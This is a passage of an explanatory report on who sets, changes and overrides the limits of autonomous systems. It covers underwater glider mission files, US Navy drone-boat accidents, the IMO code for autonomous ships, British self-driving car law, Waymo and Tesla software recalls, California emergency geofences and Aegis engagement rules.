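The Commission also promises guidelines for protecting critical infrastructure that will cover geofencing, but they will not be binding. The plan does not commit the Commission to making blocks compulsory, and the word "unintentionally" limits the aim of future geofencing to stopping careless pilots. If the Commission does require blocks, it will have to decide whether the manufacturer or the national authority that drew the zone should be able to unlock a drone for a police force at short notice.

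## Mission files and limits for uncrewed vessels

People have to program most of an underwater vehicle's decisions before it dives, because salt water absorbs ordinary radio signals within a few metres. DJI could send a pilot an unlocking licence over the internet on the morning of a flight, but nobody can do that for a vehicle 100 metres under the sea.

The Slocum glider, made by the American company Teledyne Webb Research, is a small winged vehicle that measures the ocean for weeks at a time. A pump changes its buoyancy to make it sink and rise, and its wings turn part of that movement into forward travel, so it follows a long zigzag path. At the surface, the glider gets its position by satellite and calls its pilot, the person ashore who runs the mission for the operator.

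### From general settings to a single dive

*Slocum Glider*, Teledyne Webb Research's manual for an older version of the glider, lists the glider's files from most general to most specific. The last column of the table shows how the work is usually divided.

| File | What it contains | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|
| masterdata | Definitions and default values for about 1,400 variables | Manufacturer |
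| longterm.dat | Values that the glider keeps when it loses power | Pilot or technician, by command |
| autoexec.mi | Calibration and other settings for one particular glider | Manufacturer, then the owner's technician |
| Mission file (.mi) | Behaviours and variables for one mission | Pilot |
| Detail files (.ma) | The parts of a mission that pilots adjust most often | Pilot |

When two files set the same variable, the value in the more specific file normally replaces the value in the more general one. If masterdata switches on the correction for ocean currents and the mission file switches it off, the glider flies without the correction.

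The detail files keep transfers short, which matters on a slow satellite link. The *Slocum Glider Pilot Reference* from SWFSC, a US government fisheries laboratory, lists separate files for waypoints, dives, surfacing conditions and each scientific sensor. The mission file refers to them by number. In a sample mission from Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum G2 Glider Operators Training Guide* (2012), one surfacing behaviour takes its settings from surfac01.ma, so a pilot who edits surfac10.ma by mistake will not change that behaviour.

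The file longterm.dat is meant to preserve values through a restart, so restarting the glider does not necessarily clear a value that somebody set during a bench test.

Each variable's name begins with a letter that indicates who should set it. For example, "u" marks a value that the user sets before the mission, "f" marks a factory setting, and "x" marks a value that people should never set because the software usually computes it. The manual's advice is not to change factory settings "unless you know what you are doing", but the letters are only warnings, and a pilot can change a variable by typing a short command. Masterdata is better protected because nobody can edit it as a text file, though an owner can replace it by loading a new version of the software.

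### Two depth limits that disagree

A glider dive has two depth settings. The target depth is where the glider turns and starts to climb. The abort depth is a safety limit. If the glider goes below it, the software abandons the mission and brings the glider to the surface.

Suppose a pilot moves a glider from a shallow bay to water 200 metres deep, but the mission file still contains the bay's abort depth of 100 metres. When the glider surfaces, the pilot sends a new detail file with a target depth of 150 metres.

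Both values apply because the two files set different variables, though the pilot might expect the newer, more specific file to override the old one. When the glider passes 100 metres, the software aborts the mission, and the pilot gets no measurements from deeper water. According to *TWR AUV Course notes 2010* (2010), a glider may try to resume its mission after an abort, so it could repeat the failed dive. If both files had set the target depth, the new value of 150 metres would have replaced the old one, and the glider would have dived to that depth.

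The pilot has to raise the abort depth as well, while leaving room for the glider to stop. Let *z* be the target depth, *A* the abort depth, and *B* the depth of the seabed or the hull's limit, whichever is shallower. If the glider sinks at speed *v* and takes a time *t* to stop sinking, the pilot needs

*z* + *vt* < *A* < *B* − *vt*.

A glider that sinks at 0.2 metres per second and takes 60 seconds to stop will descend another 12 metres. If the hull's depth limit is greater than the depth of the seabed, the abort depth must be between 162 and 188 metres. A shallower setting would abort normal dives, and a deeper one could let the glider hit the bottom before it stopped.

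Other gliders use the same pair of limits. A sample log in the *Seaglider File Formats Manual* shows a target depth of 150 metres and an abort depth of 210 metres. At 0.2 metres per second, a glider would take five minutes to sink the 60 metres between them, so a slightly late turn would not end the mission.

SWFSC's *OS help 1.1.2* describes a stricter arrangement on another glider. The abort depth has a stated range of 10 to 210 metres, and after an abort the mission stays halted until the abort condition is cleared. The command that clears it has an access level, so the operator can restrict who uses it. The halt prevents the glider from repeating a dangerous dive, but the glider will drift at the surface if nobody can reach it.

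### What the glider does when it hears nothing

The water prevents the pilot from changing any file during a dive, even though the files aren't locked. Once the glider surfaces, the pilot can press Control-C to take control and change almost anything. The pilot can then alter a variable, send new waypoints or depths, or load a different mission. According to the *Basestation User Guide*, Seaglider pilots can prepare changes in advance by editing control files on a computer ashore, and the glider receives the files the next time it logs in.

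Gliders are routinely out of contact, so the pilot has to decide how long a silence to allow. The sample mission in Teledyne's training guide includes a behaviour that brings the glider to the surface if it has had no contact "for a while", and a separate rule that aborts the mission if a timer has not been reset for 48,600 seconds (13.5 hours). At a forward speed of 0.3 metres per second, the glider could travel about 15 kilometres in that time, which gives a rough idea of the area a search party might have to cover.

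The same file sets the mission to abort if the battery falls below 10 volts, or 9 volts for one type of lithium battery. A pilot can disable either this safety rule or the timer by entering a negative number for it, perhaps by accident.

The older manual describes a backup hardware timer that starts an abort after 18 hours without a satellite position fix or a keystroke from the pilot. If one glider had both timers, the hardware timer would act four and a half hours after the software timer should have. The glider also carries an emergency weight that it can drop to stay afloat. After dropping the weight, it has to wait at the surface for a boat, and the manual suggests that pilots set it to call less often to save the battery.

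A glider log from Rutgers (2024) shows these layers in use. On 8 September 2024, a surfacing behaviour brought the glider up because it had been out of contact for a while. The log also records nine aborts since the last reset. The latest happened three days earlier, when a surfacing behaviour with the same name went into an error state. The abort rules thus covered a failure in a behaviour meant to bring the glider up.

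An abort brings the glider to the surface but does not specify what it should do next. According to the 2010 course notes, operators must write a rescue mission. This mission might test the glider, call the pilot and continue the original mission after a set time.

A deployment checklist from Rutgers (2021) includes an in-water test of the depth rule. Staff run a short mission and confirm that it aborts for excess depth and that people on the boat saw the glider dive and resurface. The test shows that the rule works on that glider, but not that the main mission contains the right depth. Staff also check that the glider will start in its normal operating program. The manual says people must delete any leftover simulator file before a real mission.

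### The US Navy's drone-boat tests in 2025

Operators can reach a drone boat on the surface by radio throughout its mission, so they can correct a bad setting on the way but can also send a wrong command at any moment. The press reported three failures in US Navy tests between May and July 2025, but much of its information about the causes came from unnamed sources or from a document that few people have seen.

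In June, a support boat was towing a drone boat from BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. The Reuters report of 20 August, carried by Taiwan News and Dawn, attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* dates the accident to 23 June and reports that someone had accidentally sent the drone a command.

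In July, another drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit it from the side, rode over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. Two of the agency's sources verified video that supports this account. Reuters identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea, and The Maritime Executive judged from the boats' appearance that Saronic made the stalled boat and BlackSea made the one that hit it.

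The causes are less certain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. This is an allegation, and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract for autonomy software with L3Harris, a defence company. The pause does not show that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

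The earliest failure was the last to be reported, in The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (27 November 2025). Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post critical of the defence company Anduril, retells the newspaper's account. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in May when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them in, finishing at 9 the next morning.

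The boats were using Anduril's Lattice software. According to the blog, a routine Navy follow-up report said that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added warnings. The sailors' comments are evidence of how seriously they took the incident but do not identify the fault. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

If the account of the towing accident is right, better protection against intruders would not have prevented it. The command came from somebody on the Navy's side, so a digital signature on it would have been valid. A safety rule that blocked the engine during a tow could have helped, as long as the crew remembered to enter the start of the tow in the software. A switch that physically disconnects the engine would be simpler and would also protect against a software fault.

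The reported breakdown in communication points to a different weakness, in the settings that two companies' systems share. For instance, a boat's controller might idle the engine after two seconds without a valid command, while the autonomy software sends a command every three seconds. Each program could pass its own tests, but the boat would keep stopping. The press accounts don't show that this mismatch occurred, but it illustrates why a navy has to test the boat and the outside software together and name one party to approve their shared settings.

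People have to choose a safe response for when a boat can't interpret its instructions, based on where it is operating and how much traffic is nearby. Idling works for one boat in empty water, but 30 idle boats can block an exercise, and the boat that stalled in July was hit within sight of its operators.

### The international code for uncrewed ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including ships that still have some crew. It excludes warships, so it would not have applied to the Navy's boats.

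The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the organisation expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments can test the current text and report what they learn. U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the same forecast and describes the code as a framework for ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The resolution that adopted the code also calls for governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable.

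Autonomous ships must still follow the binding conventions on safety at sea and on preventing collisions. The new code supplements those conventions where they assume a crew is on board.

### What the flag state approves

A ship's flag state is the country that registers it. Under the code, that country's maritime administration approves the ship, and either the administration or an organisation it recognises issues a safety certificate. A record attached to the certificate describes the ship's "operational envelope", which is what the ship can do and the limits within which it can operate safely. The limits can include wave height, visibility, traffic and radio coverage. Within this envelope, each automated system has its own operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work.

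For each phase of the voyage, the record lists whether a person or software performs each function, who supervises it and from where. This resembles PACT's separate levels for separate tasks more than a single authorisation level for the whole ship. The adopted text of the framework contains no four-level scale of autonomy, although gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that it does.

A hypothetical coastal cargo ship has a record that allows waves of up to 3 metres. If a camera fails but radar and a second camera still give a good enough view, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may carry on. If the waves reach 3.5 metres, the ship has left its envelope and should enter a "fallback state", a response its designers defined in advance. It might slow down and hold its position away from the shipping lane. If that fails, the operator turns to a contingency plan.

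The code calls for evidence that a fallback state will not create an intolerable risk to people, other ships or the environment. Stopping the engines might be acceptable in open water but not in a harbour entrance, so a ship may need several fallback states.

Editing a file is not enough to change the approved conditions. The ship should have an additional survey after a major modification, which can include a software update that may affect the system's compatibility, security or stability. If a change alters the ship's concept of operations, the document describing its intended use, the relevant part of the risk assessment should be repeated. The administration can decide how much work this requires. The code gives the example of a control centre approved to run one ship that wants to add a second.

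### The master, the remote operator and the company

A human master should be responsible for the ship at all times, whatever the software is doing. The master may work from a control centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any moment.

In the next table, "company" means the shipowner or another organisation, such as a manager, that has taken over responsibility for running the ship.

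| Party | What it answers for | Power over the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Flag state | Approving the ship and overseeing its certificates | Approves the envelope and can impose operating conditions |
| Company | Procedures, training, and the division of work between ship and shore | Sets procedures within the approval; has to involve the flag state in major changes |
| Master | Safe operation throughout the voyage | Approves the voyage plan and every change to it |
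| Remote operator | The tasks assigned to that person | Can intervene or override the software when necessary |

The navigation system should be unable to use a new or modified voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it, even if the system wrote the plan itself. The software can still make small deviations within limits that people set beforehand, and it should alert the master when conditions call for a larger one.

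A remote operator should have qualifications at least equal to those that international rules require of seafarers doing the same work. The override for the navigation system should be simple, work immediately, and be independent of that system. Independence would help in a case like the Navy's stalled boats, where the software had stopped responding normally.

If the radio link fails, a master ashore is still responsible for the ship but can't approve a new plan or override anything. The ship should enter a fallback state if necessary. Its behaviour then depends on choices that the designers and the company made and the flag state approved, perhaps years earlier. If the fallback state sends the ship into danger, it seems unfair to blame the master for a limit that somebody else set.

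The case for keeping one responsible master is that somebody must have a duty to act while action is still possible. Without a master, the company could blame the software supplier, and the supplier could blame the remote operator. The code also requires that masters have enough time and information before they take over, to give them a realistic chance of doing the job. It does not specify how many ships one master may command at once, which could matter a great deal if several raise an alarm in the same storm.

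The party responsible for safe operation is not necessarily the one who pays after an accident. The adopted code contains no rules on compensation, and gCaptain lists liability for the decisions of autonomous systems among the issues that remained unresolved during the code's review. The code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, which operators should keep for at least 30 days. A court could use these logs to establish whether a collision resulted from the master's plan, a remote operator's command or a limit that the flag state had approved.

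## Who may change how a self-driving car drives

Under the British government's plans, a minister will authorise a car to drive itself in particular places and circumstances before anyone may use it that way, much as a flag state approves an uncrewed ship for stated conditions before it sails. In the United States, companies can generally put driving software on the road without federal approval, though the federal regulator can make them correct it afterwards. In both countries, a company can replace the software in its whole fleet within days, so a car may drive differently a few months after officials assess it.

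### The self-driving test

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies to England, Wales and Scotland. A car passes its self-driving test if it was designed or adapted so that a feature lets it travel autonomously, and if the feature can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is watching the car or the road in order to step in immediately. A system that needs a driver to keep watch therefore fails the test.

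"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so the car does not have to be perfect. Whether it meets these standards also depends on where and when it will drive itself. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the official explanatory notes, gives the example of a vehicle that can drive itself only on a motorway in daylight.

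A car that passes still needs authorisation from the Secretary of State for Transport, who can grant it to one vehicle or to a whole type. The authorisation must identify each self-driving feature and specify how a person turns it on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which it passes the test. It takes effect when the government enters it in a public register. The authorisation can cover every car of a type on every journey until somebody varies or withdraws it, whereas the surveying company's flight manager authorised one drone for one flight.

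Type approval is older than authorisation and separate from it. Officials check that a model meets technical standards for safety, security and emissions. The Vehicle Certification Agency will carry out both processes, according to the Department for Transport's 2025 request for evidence on the detailed rules, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*.

### Who answers for the car

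Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company or person with general responsibility for keeping the car able to pass the test. This will probably be the carmaker or the firm that wrote the driving software. It needs a good reputation and enough money. The Department for Transport suggests the money should cover software updates throughout the vehicle's life. If the entity went bankrupt, thousands of cars could be left with faults that nobody had a duty to repair.

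Some features, such as one that drives only on motorways, need a person in the car who can take over. While the feature is on, that person is the user-in-charge. Other features can complete a whole journey with only passengers or parcels aboard, and a licensed no-user-in-charge operator must oversee those trips.

| Party | Duty | Power over how the car drives |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of State | Authorises features and monitors the fleet | Can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation |
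| Authorised self-driving entity | Keeps the car able to pass the test | Can update the software, under rules still to come |
| User-in-charge | Stays awake, sober and ready to take over | Can switch the feature off and drive |
| No-user-in-charge operator | Detects and deals with problems on a journey | Can advise the car remotely; the scope for remote driving is undecided |

The user-in-charge is not liable for offences that arise from the way the car drives itself. This protection normally ends if the car issues a timed demand to take control, called a transition demand, and the time runs out. The Act does not set the time, but a UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop. The user also loses the protection by deliberately interfering with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised places.

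The operator's staff might identify an object the car can't recognise or suggest a path around it. The department thinks this help should not be safety-critical and the software should keep final responsibility for the driving. That seems sensible, since the radio link could fail while the car waits for an answer.

The Secretary of State can act without the company's agreement if the car commits a single traffic infraction, breaches a requirement or no longer passes the test everywhere it is authorised. Suspicion alone is enough for the Secretary of State to suspend the authorisation or vary it temporarily during an inquiry. Either measure can take effect as soon as the company receives notice, and a user-in-charge may be reading on the motorway at that moment. The explanatory notes suggest that the feature might be deactivated remotely. Switching it off abruptly at 70 miles per hour would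 be dangerous, so the car would first have to issue a transition demand or finish the journey.

### Ten draft principles

The Secretary of State cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, which needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The government invited comments on a draft from 17 June to 9 September 2026, as *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) announced. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), self-driving vehicles should:

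1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. maintain control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
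10. take account of the territory where they operate.

The ninth principle gives legal weight to the operational design domain. A self-driving car should recognise its limits and have a plan for when it may be about to exceed them.

The draft sets a standard "equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers", although the Act would allow a higher one. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported this standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some critics consider the standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The Department for Transport replies that the standard is already higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes distracted and impaired drivers. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would delay cars that are expected to prevent crashes.

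Others wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this partly because early British fleets will be too small to produce the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for the simulated rocket flights, a company would need about 30 million miles without a serious crash to support the claim that its cars are at least as safe. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take six years to cover that distance. The company would almost certainly update their software in that time, and somebody would then have to decide how many of the earlier miles still counted as evidence.

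Waymo has a much larger fleet of driverless taxis. The consultation cites the company's peer-reviewed research, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company itself and from American roads. They also combine a whole fleet's driving over a long period, so they can't show that the latest software is as safe as earlier versions.

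Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, criticise the draft for not expressly addressing cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring. They consider the instruction that cars be "considerate around" vulnerable people weaker than the standard it is supposed to serve. The draft also has cars "seeking to" minimise risk. Stewarts would require them to take active steps to do so, but accepts that this may be too ambitious at first.

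Industry bodies were more satisfied. ITS UK, in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), called the draft a sensible foundation. The technology association techUK also supported it in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but asked for more guidance and a public document showing where the wider rules address each concern, including cyber resilience.

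The department considered a principle on software updates but left it out because the conditions attached to each authorisation can require updates. It is reasonable to keep a statement about driving separate from rules about maintenance. But the government has not yet published the authorisation conditions, so critics can't check whether they require updates.

### What the government still has to decide

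Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* gives 2027 as the target for full implementation, which is a tight timetable. Roads minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final principles would be put before Parliament the following year, and techUK does not expect the consultation on the wider rules until around the turn of the year. The government also wants to follow a UN regulation on automated driving systems, which should come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

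Officials have yet to settle several details that affect control of the car. They have asked how long a transition period should last, how many cars one remote assistant may support, and whether geofencing should play a part in approving where a car may drive itself. Without geofencing, a car authorised only for motorways would need another way to detect that it had left one.

Passenger services also involve local bodies. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) proposed criteria for consenting to these services, such as road danger, congestion and accessibility. techUK replied that local consent works best when it aligns with the national framework. A city might reasonably refuse a service that adds to traffic even if every car in it is safe, but separate local rules on driving behaviour could require a company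 to use different software on each side of a boundary.

### When the software changes after authorisation

The Act's authorisation provisions contain no separate rule for software updates. Instead, the self-driving entity has a continuing responsibility to keep the car able to pass the test. If an update makes the car unable to pass, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, whether or not the entity asked anyone first.

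Two other provisions limit what an update can do. An authorisation names the places and circumstances in which a feature may drive, so a company that wants to extend a motorway feature to city streets needs a variation. A vehicle type must also be described narrowly enough that one assessment applies equally to every vehicle of that type. A large enough change to the software could arguably take a car outside its type, but the Act does not specify how large. An update that makes the car leave a smaller gap when it merges might need no approval.

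Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Department for Transport asked how it should manage changes to software or functions and when those changes should require reauthorisation. Until regulations settle this, it will be unclear how much freedom a British self-driving entity will have to make such changes.

UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, fills part of the gap through type approval. It requires a manufacturer to run a software update management system, which an approval authority must assess and certify. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine and record whether it affects any function that type approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which can extend the approval or require a new one. Identification numbers link the approved functions to the software that runs them, so an inspector can check whether a car has the right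 version.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to protect updates from tampering, tell the user about them and make sure that installing them cannot endanger a moving car. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

These are mostly rules about process. The manufacturer first judges whether an update matters, so the authority may never examine one the manufacturer classes as minor. Type approval also does not determine whether the car still passes the self-driving test. According to the official policy background to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers can use the Act to require management systems for safety, security and software updates.

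Owners have very little control over how the car drives. The Act extends existing offences of tampering and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software, so an owner who edits the car's following distance could commit a crime. An owner who fails to install an update may also receive less compensation after a crash, because a court could treat this as contributory negligence.

Local authorities may gain some influence over how the car drives without changing its software. Ministers can require them to publish traffic orders, such as speed limits, road closures and bus lanes, as digital data for self-driving vehicles. A council that lowers a limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour could then slow every self-driving car on that road within minutes. A typing error in the data could make the cars speed up, so they still need to read the road signs.

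### Updates and recalls in the United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards mainly cover equipment, such as brakes and lights, and do not include a general driving test for software. A company that wants its cars to brake earlier can make the change without a federal official's approval. It typically changes the program, tests it in simulation and on the road, and digitally signs it. It may then send the update to a small part of the fleet and watch for problems before releasing it to the rest. The cars check the signature and install the new version, usually while parked.

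A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect in a car's software must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and remedy it for free. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall. The remedy may be the same over-the-air update that the company would have sent anyway, but a recall puts the fault on public record and creates a legal duty to repair the affected cars.

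### Waymo and the closed freeways

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo taxi in Phoenix failed to recognise the signs closing a freeway ramp and drove into a planned construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events, and it restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

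The problem recurred on 18 May, when seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) notes that this recall was the company's second in just over a month.

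NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 17 June, covers 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation driving system, all capable of driverless freeway travel. It attributes the fault to a failure to recognise construction zones, to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. Better cameras would help only with recognition, because a car that ranks hazards wrongly can detect the cones and still drive between them.

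The June form described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating procedures. Waymo gave more detail in an updated version submitted to NHTSA on 2 July. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones and expanded the help that remote staff can give. It began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

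Waymo appears to have verified the remedy itself. Both versions of the form describe decisions by its own committee and board, and neither mentions an outside test of the new software. In its letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA acknowledges the recall and asks Waymo to check that the details match its records, but does not certify that the remedy works.

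Waymo had also judged its April measures itself, and seven cars entered construction lanes within a month. The two groups of events differed somewhat, since the Phoenix cars passed signs on closed ramps and the Bay Area cars drove between cones from an open lane. The April measures may have worked as Waymo intended, but before the cars returned to the freeway, an outside reviewer might have asked whether the measures also covered cones.

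Waymo limited the danger quickly by restricting where its cars could drive, which was much faster than changing how they drove. It restricted freeway driving one day after the Bay Area events, while the last car received the new software almost six weeks later. Quartz (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the restriction was voluntary. Waymo could impose it easily because it owned all the affected vehicles. A manufacturer that had sold them would have had to switch off a feature its customers had paid for.

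### Tesla's rolling stops and later driving styles

Unlike Waymo's passengers, Tesla's drivers can choose how the car drives. Tesla's system, long sold in the United States as Full Self-Driving, requires the driver to keep watching the road, so it would fail the British self-driving test. In 2021 Tesla offered three driving styles: Chill, Average and Assertive. In Assertive, the car could perform rolling stops, slowing down at stop signs without halting.

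According to Tesla's recall report of January 2022, its cars could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the driver had enabled the function, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. American traffic law requires a full stop. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with an over-the-air update. It reported no known crashes or injuries.

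The conditions for rolling through a junction depended on the cameras detecting everyone nearby, whereas a full stop also protects people the car has missed. The conditions otherwise resemble sensible safety rules, and many human drivers roll through empty junctions too. The driver could accept the risk of a missed detection for themselves but not for a child about to step off the kerb. Neither Tesla, which wrote the option, nor the driver, who selected it, could make it lawful.

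The recall removed one behaviour but still let drivers choose among driving styles. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 vehicles because the system could, among other things, enter junctions with stop signs without stopping completely. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the system had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes. The same month, Tesla introduced a style called Mad Max, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes, and NHTSA asked the company for information about it. The regulator correctly noted that the human driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law, but this doesn't settle how much unlawful driving a manufacturer may offer as an option.

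Tesla has renamed the system in Europe. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, connects the new name to the company's hopes for EU and UK approval. The name also fits the British Act better, which makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could confuse people into thinking they need not pay attention. Each driving style offered on an authorised self-driving car in Britain would presumably have to pass the test, because the car must be able to drive legally in whichever style the user selects.

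### California's notices and emergency boundaries

Some American states impose their own controls, so the contrast between Britain, which requires permission beforehand, and the United States, which corrects problems afterwards, is not complete. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles before it can run driverless cars for the public. State rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 also give police and emergency officials some power over cars already on the road.

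Police previously had difficulty ticketing a driverless car for an illegal turn, because a traffic ticket normally goes to the driver. An officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Repeated notices about the same kind of turn may reveal a pattern, and the department can respond by restricting the company's permit. The notice itself does not change the car's software.

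Manufacturers must also answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds. A firefighter who finds a driverless taxi parked across a hose has no driver to ask, so the person who answers needs the authority and the tools to move the car.

Emergency officials can also direct a company to keep its cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This is a geofence that a public official draws while the cars are moving, whereas DJI drew its own no-fly zones and later withdrew them. The official can issue the direction without understanding the car's software or getting the company to agree that the area is dangerous.

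The arrangement depends on communications, and an earthquake that made a district unsafe could also bring down the mobile network, leaving the cars inside with their old instructions. Companies also need to authenticate each direction, or someone could clear a city centre of taxis by sending a false one. A car already inside the boundary may be safer if it stops than if it drives out past the fire engines, so the company has to decide in advance how its software should carry out such a direction.

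### Federal standards for behaviour

Federal officials plan to add standards for how automated vehicles drive. These could cover situations such as closed lanes, school buses and emergency vehicles, which the existing equipment standards barely address. The new standards would not necessarily bring the country closer to the British system, because manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards and might still release software without showing it to the government.

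A standard might have its main effect after something has gone wrong. To order a recall today, NHTSA generally has to show that a behaviour amounts to a safety defect, which leaves room for argument about how much risk is unreasonable. If a standard required cars to stay out of coned-off lanes, NHTSA could order a recall because a car had failed to meet it. Such a standard would need a test specific enough to enforce, and it is hard to write one that doesn't lead companies to prepare their cars for only one arrangement of cones.

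### Whether approval first is safer

The argument for prior approval is that a company can overlook its own mistakes, and an outside reviewer doesn't have the same reasons to overlook them. Engineers who forgot a situation when they wrote the software may forget it again when they design the tests, and their employer loses money every day the cars stay off the freeway.

Against this, an approval process can leave a known fault on the road while officials read the paperwork. Let *q* be the probability that an update contains a serious new fault that a reviewer would catch, and *H* the harm that fault would do before the company noticed and withdrew it. Let *h* be the daily harm from leaving the old software in use, and *A* the number of days the review takes. Review before release is better if

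*qH* > *hA*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an update has a 2 per cent chance of containing such a fault, which would do 1,000 units of harm. The review then prevents 20 units of harm on average. If the review takes 14 days and the old fault does 3 units of harm a day, the delay causes 42 units of harm, so the company should release the update at once.

The review becomes worth having if the company takes the cars off the freeway while it waits, because the remaining loss might then be 0.5 units a day in longer journeys, or 7 over the fortnight. Waymo was in roughly this position in May and June 2026. Its cars were already under freeway restrictions, so an outside check would mainly have meant some lost revenue for the company and some lost time for its passengers. The claim that approval delays repairs is therefore weaker when somebody can restrict the car immediately, as British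 ministers will be able to do by suspending or temporarily varying an authorisation.

Restrictions help less with some faults than with others. A car that misjudges cyclists does so on almost any street, so the only safe restriction may be to switch the self-driving feature off. A user-in-charge can then drive home, but a fleet of driverless taxis has to stop operating.

The value of *q* also depends on the reviewer. A regulator whose few engineers rely on the company's own simulations may catch very little and still take the full 14 days. Britain has not yet authorised a car under the Act, so there is no British record to compare with the American one.

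One compromise would require approval for every change except those that make a car more cautious. Waymo's remedy shows why it is hard to tell which changes those are. The new software gives construction zones more priority, so it gives other freeway hazards relatively less. A car that slows down for a suspected construction zone could also be hit from behind if there isn't one. China requires validation of every update to driving control, which avoids this problem but also delays urgent repairs.

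A better rule for urgent repairs might let the company install an update immediately but keep the restriction in place until an outside reviewer had checked the update. Under that rule, Waymo's cars would have received their new software in June and stayed off the freeways a little longer.

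## Pre-set limits on weapon systems

A warship's crew may have less than a minute between spotting a missile and being hit by it, which is too little time to debate what the ship's weapons may shoot at. The captain therefore approves rules in advance for which approaching objects count as targets and whether a person has to approve each shot.

### Stored engagement rules on Aegis ships

Aegis, the US Navy's main air defence system, connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The crew stores the system's engagement rules as "doctrine statements". Each statement lists criteria the ship can measure, such as an object's speed, height, heading and distance, and sets what Aegis does when an object meets them. The criteria can also include the object's response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

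Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, gives one of the fullest public accounts in *Army of None* (2018), describing four modes.

| Mode | What Aegis does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows what the radar has found | Chooses the target and controls the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Carries out some of the steps | Decides whether to fire |
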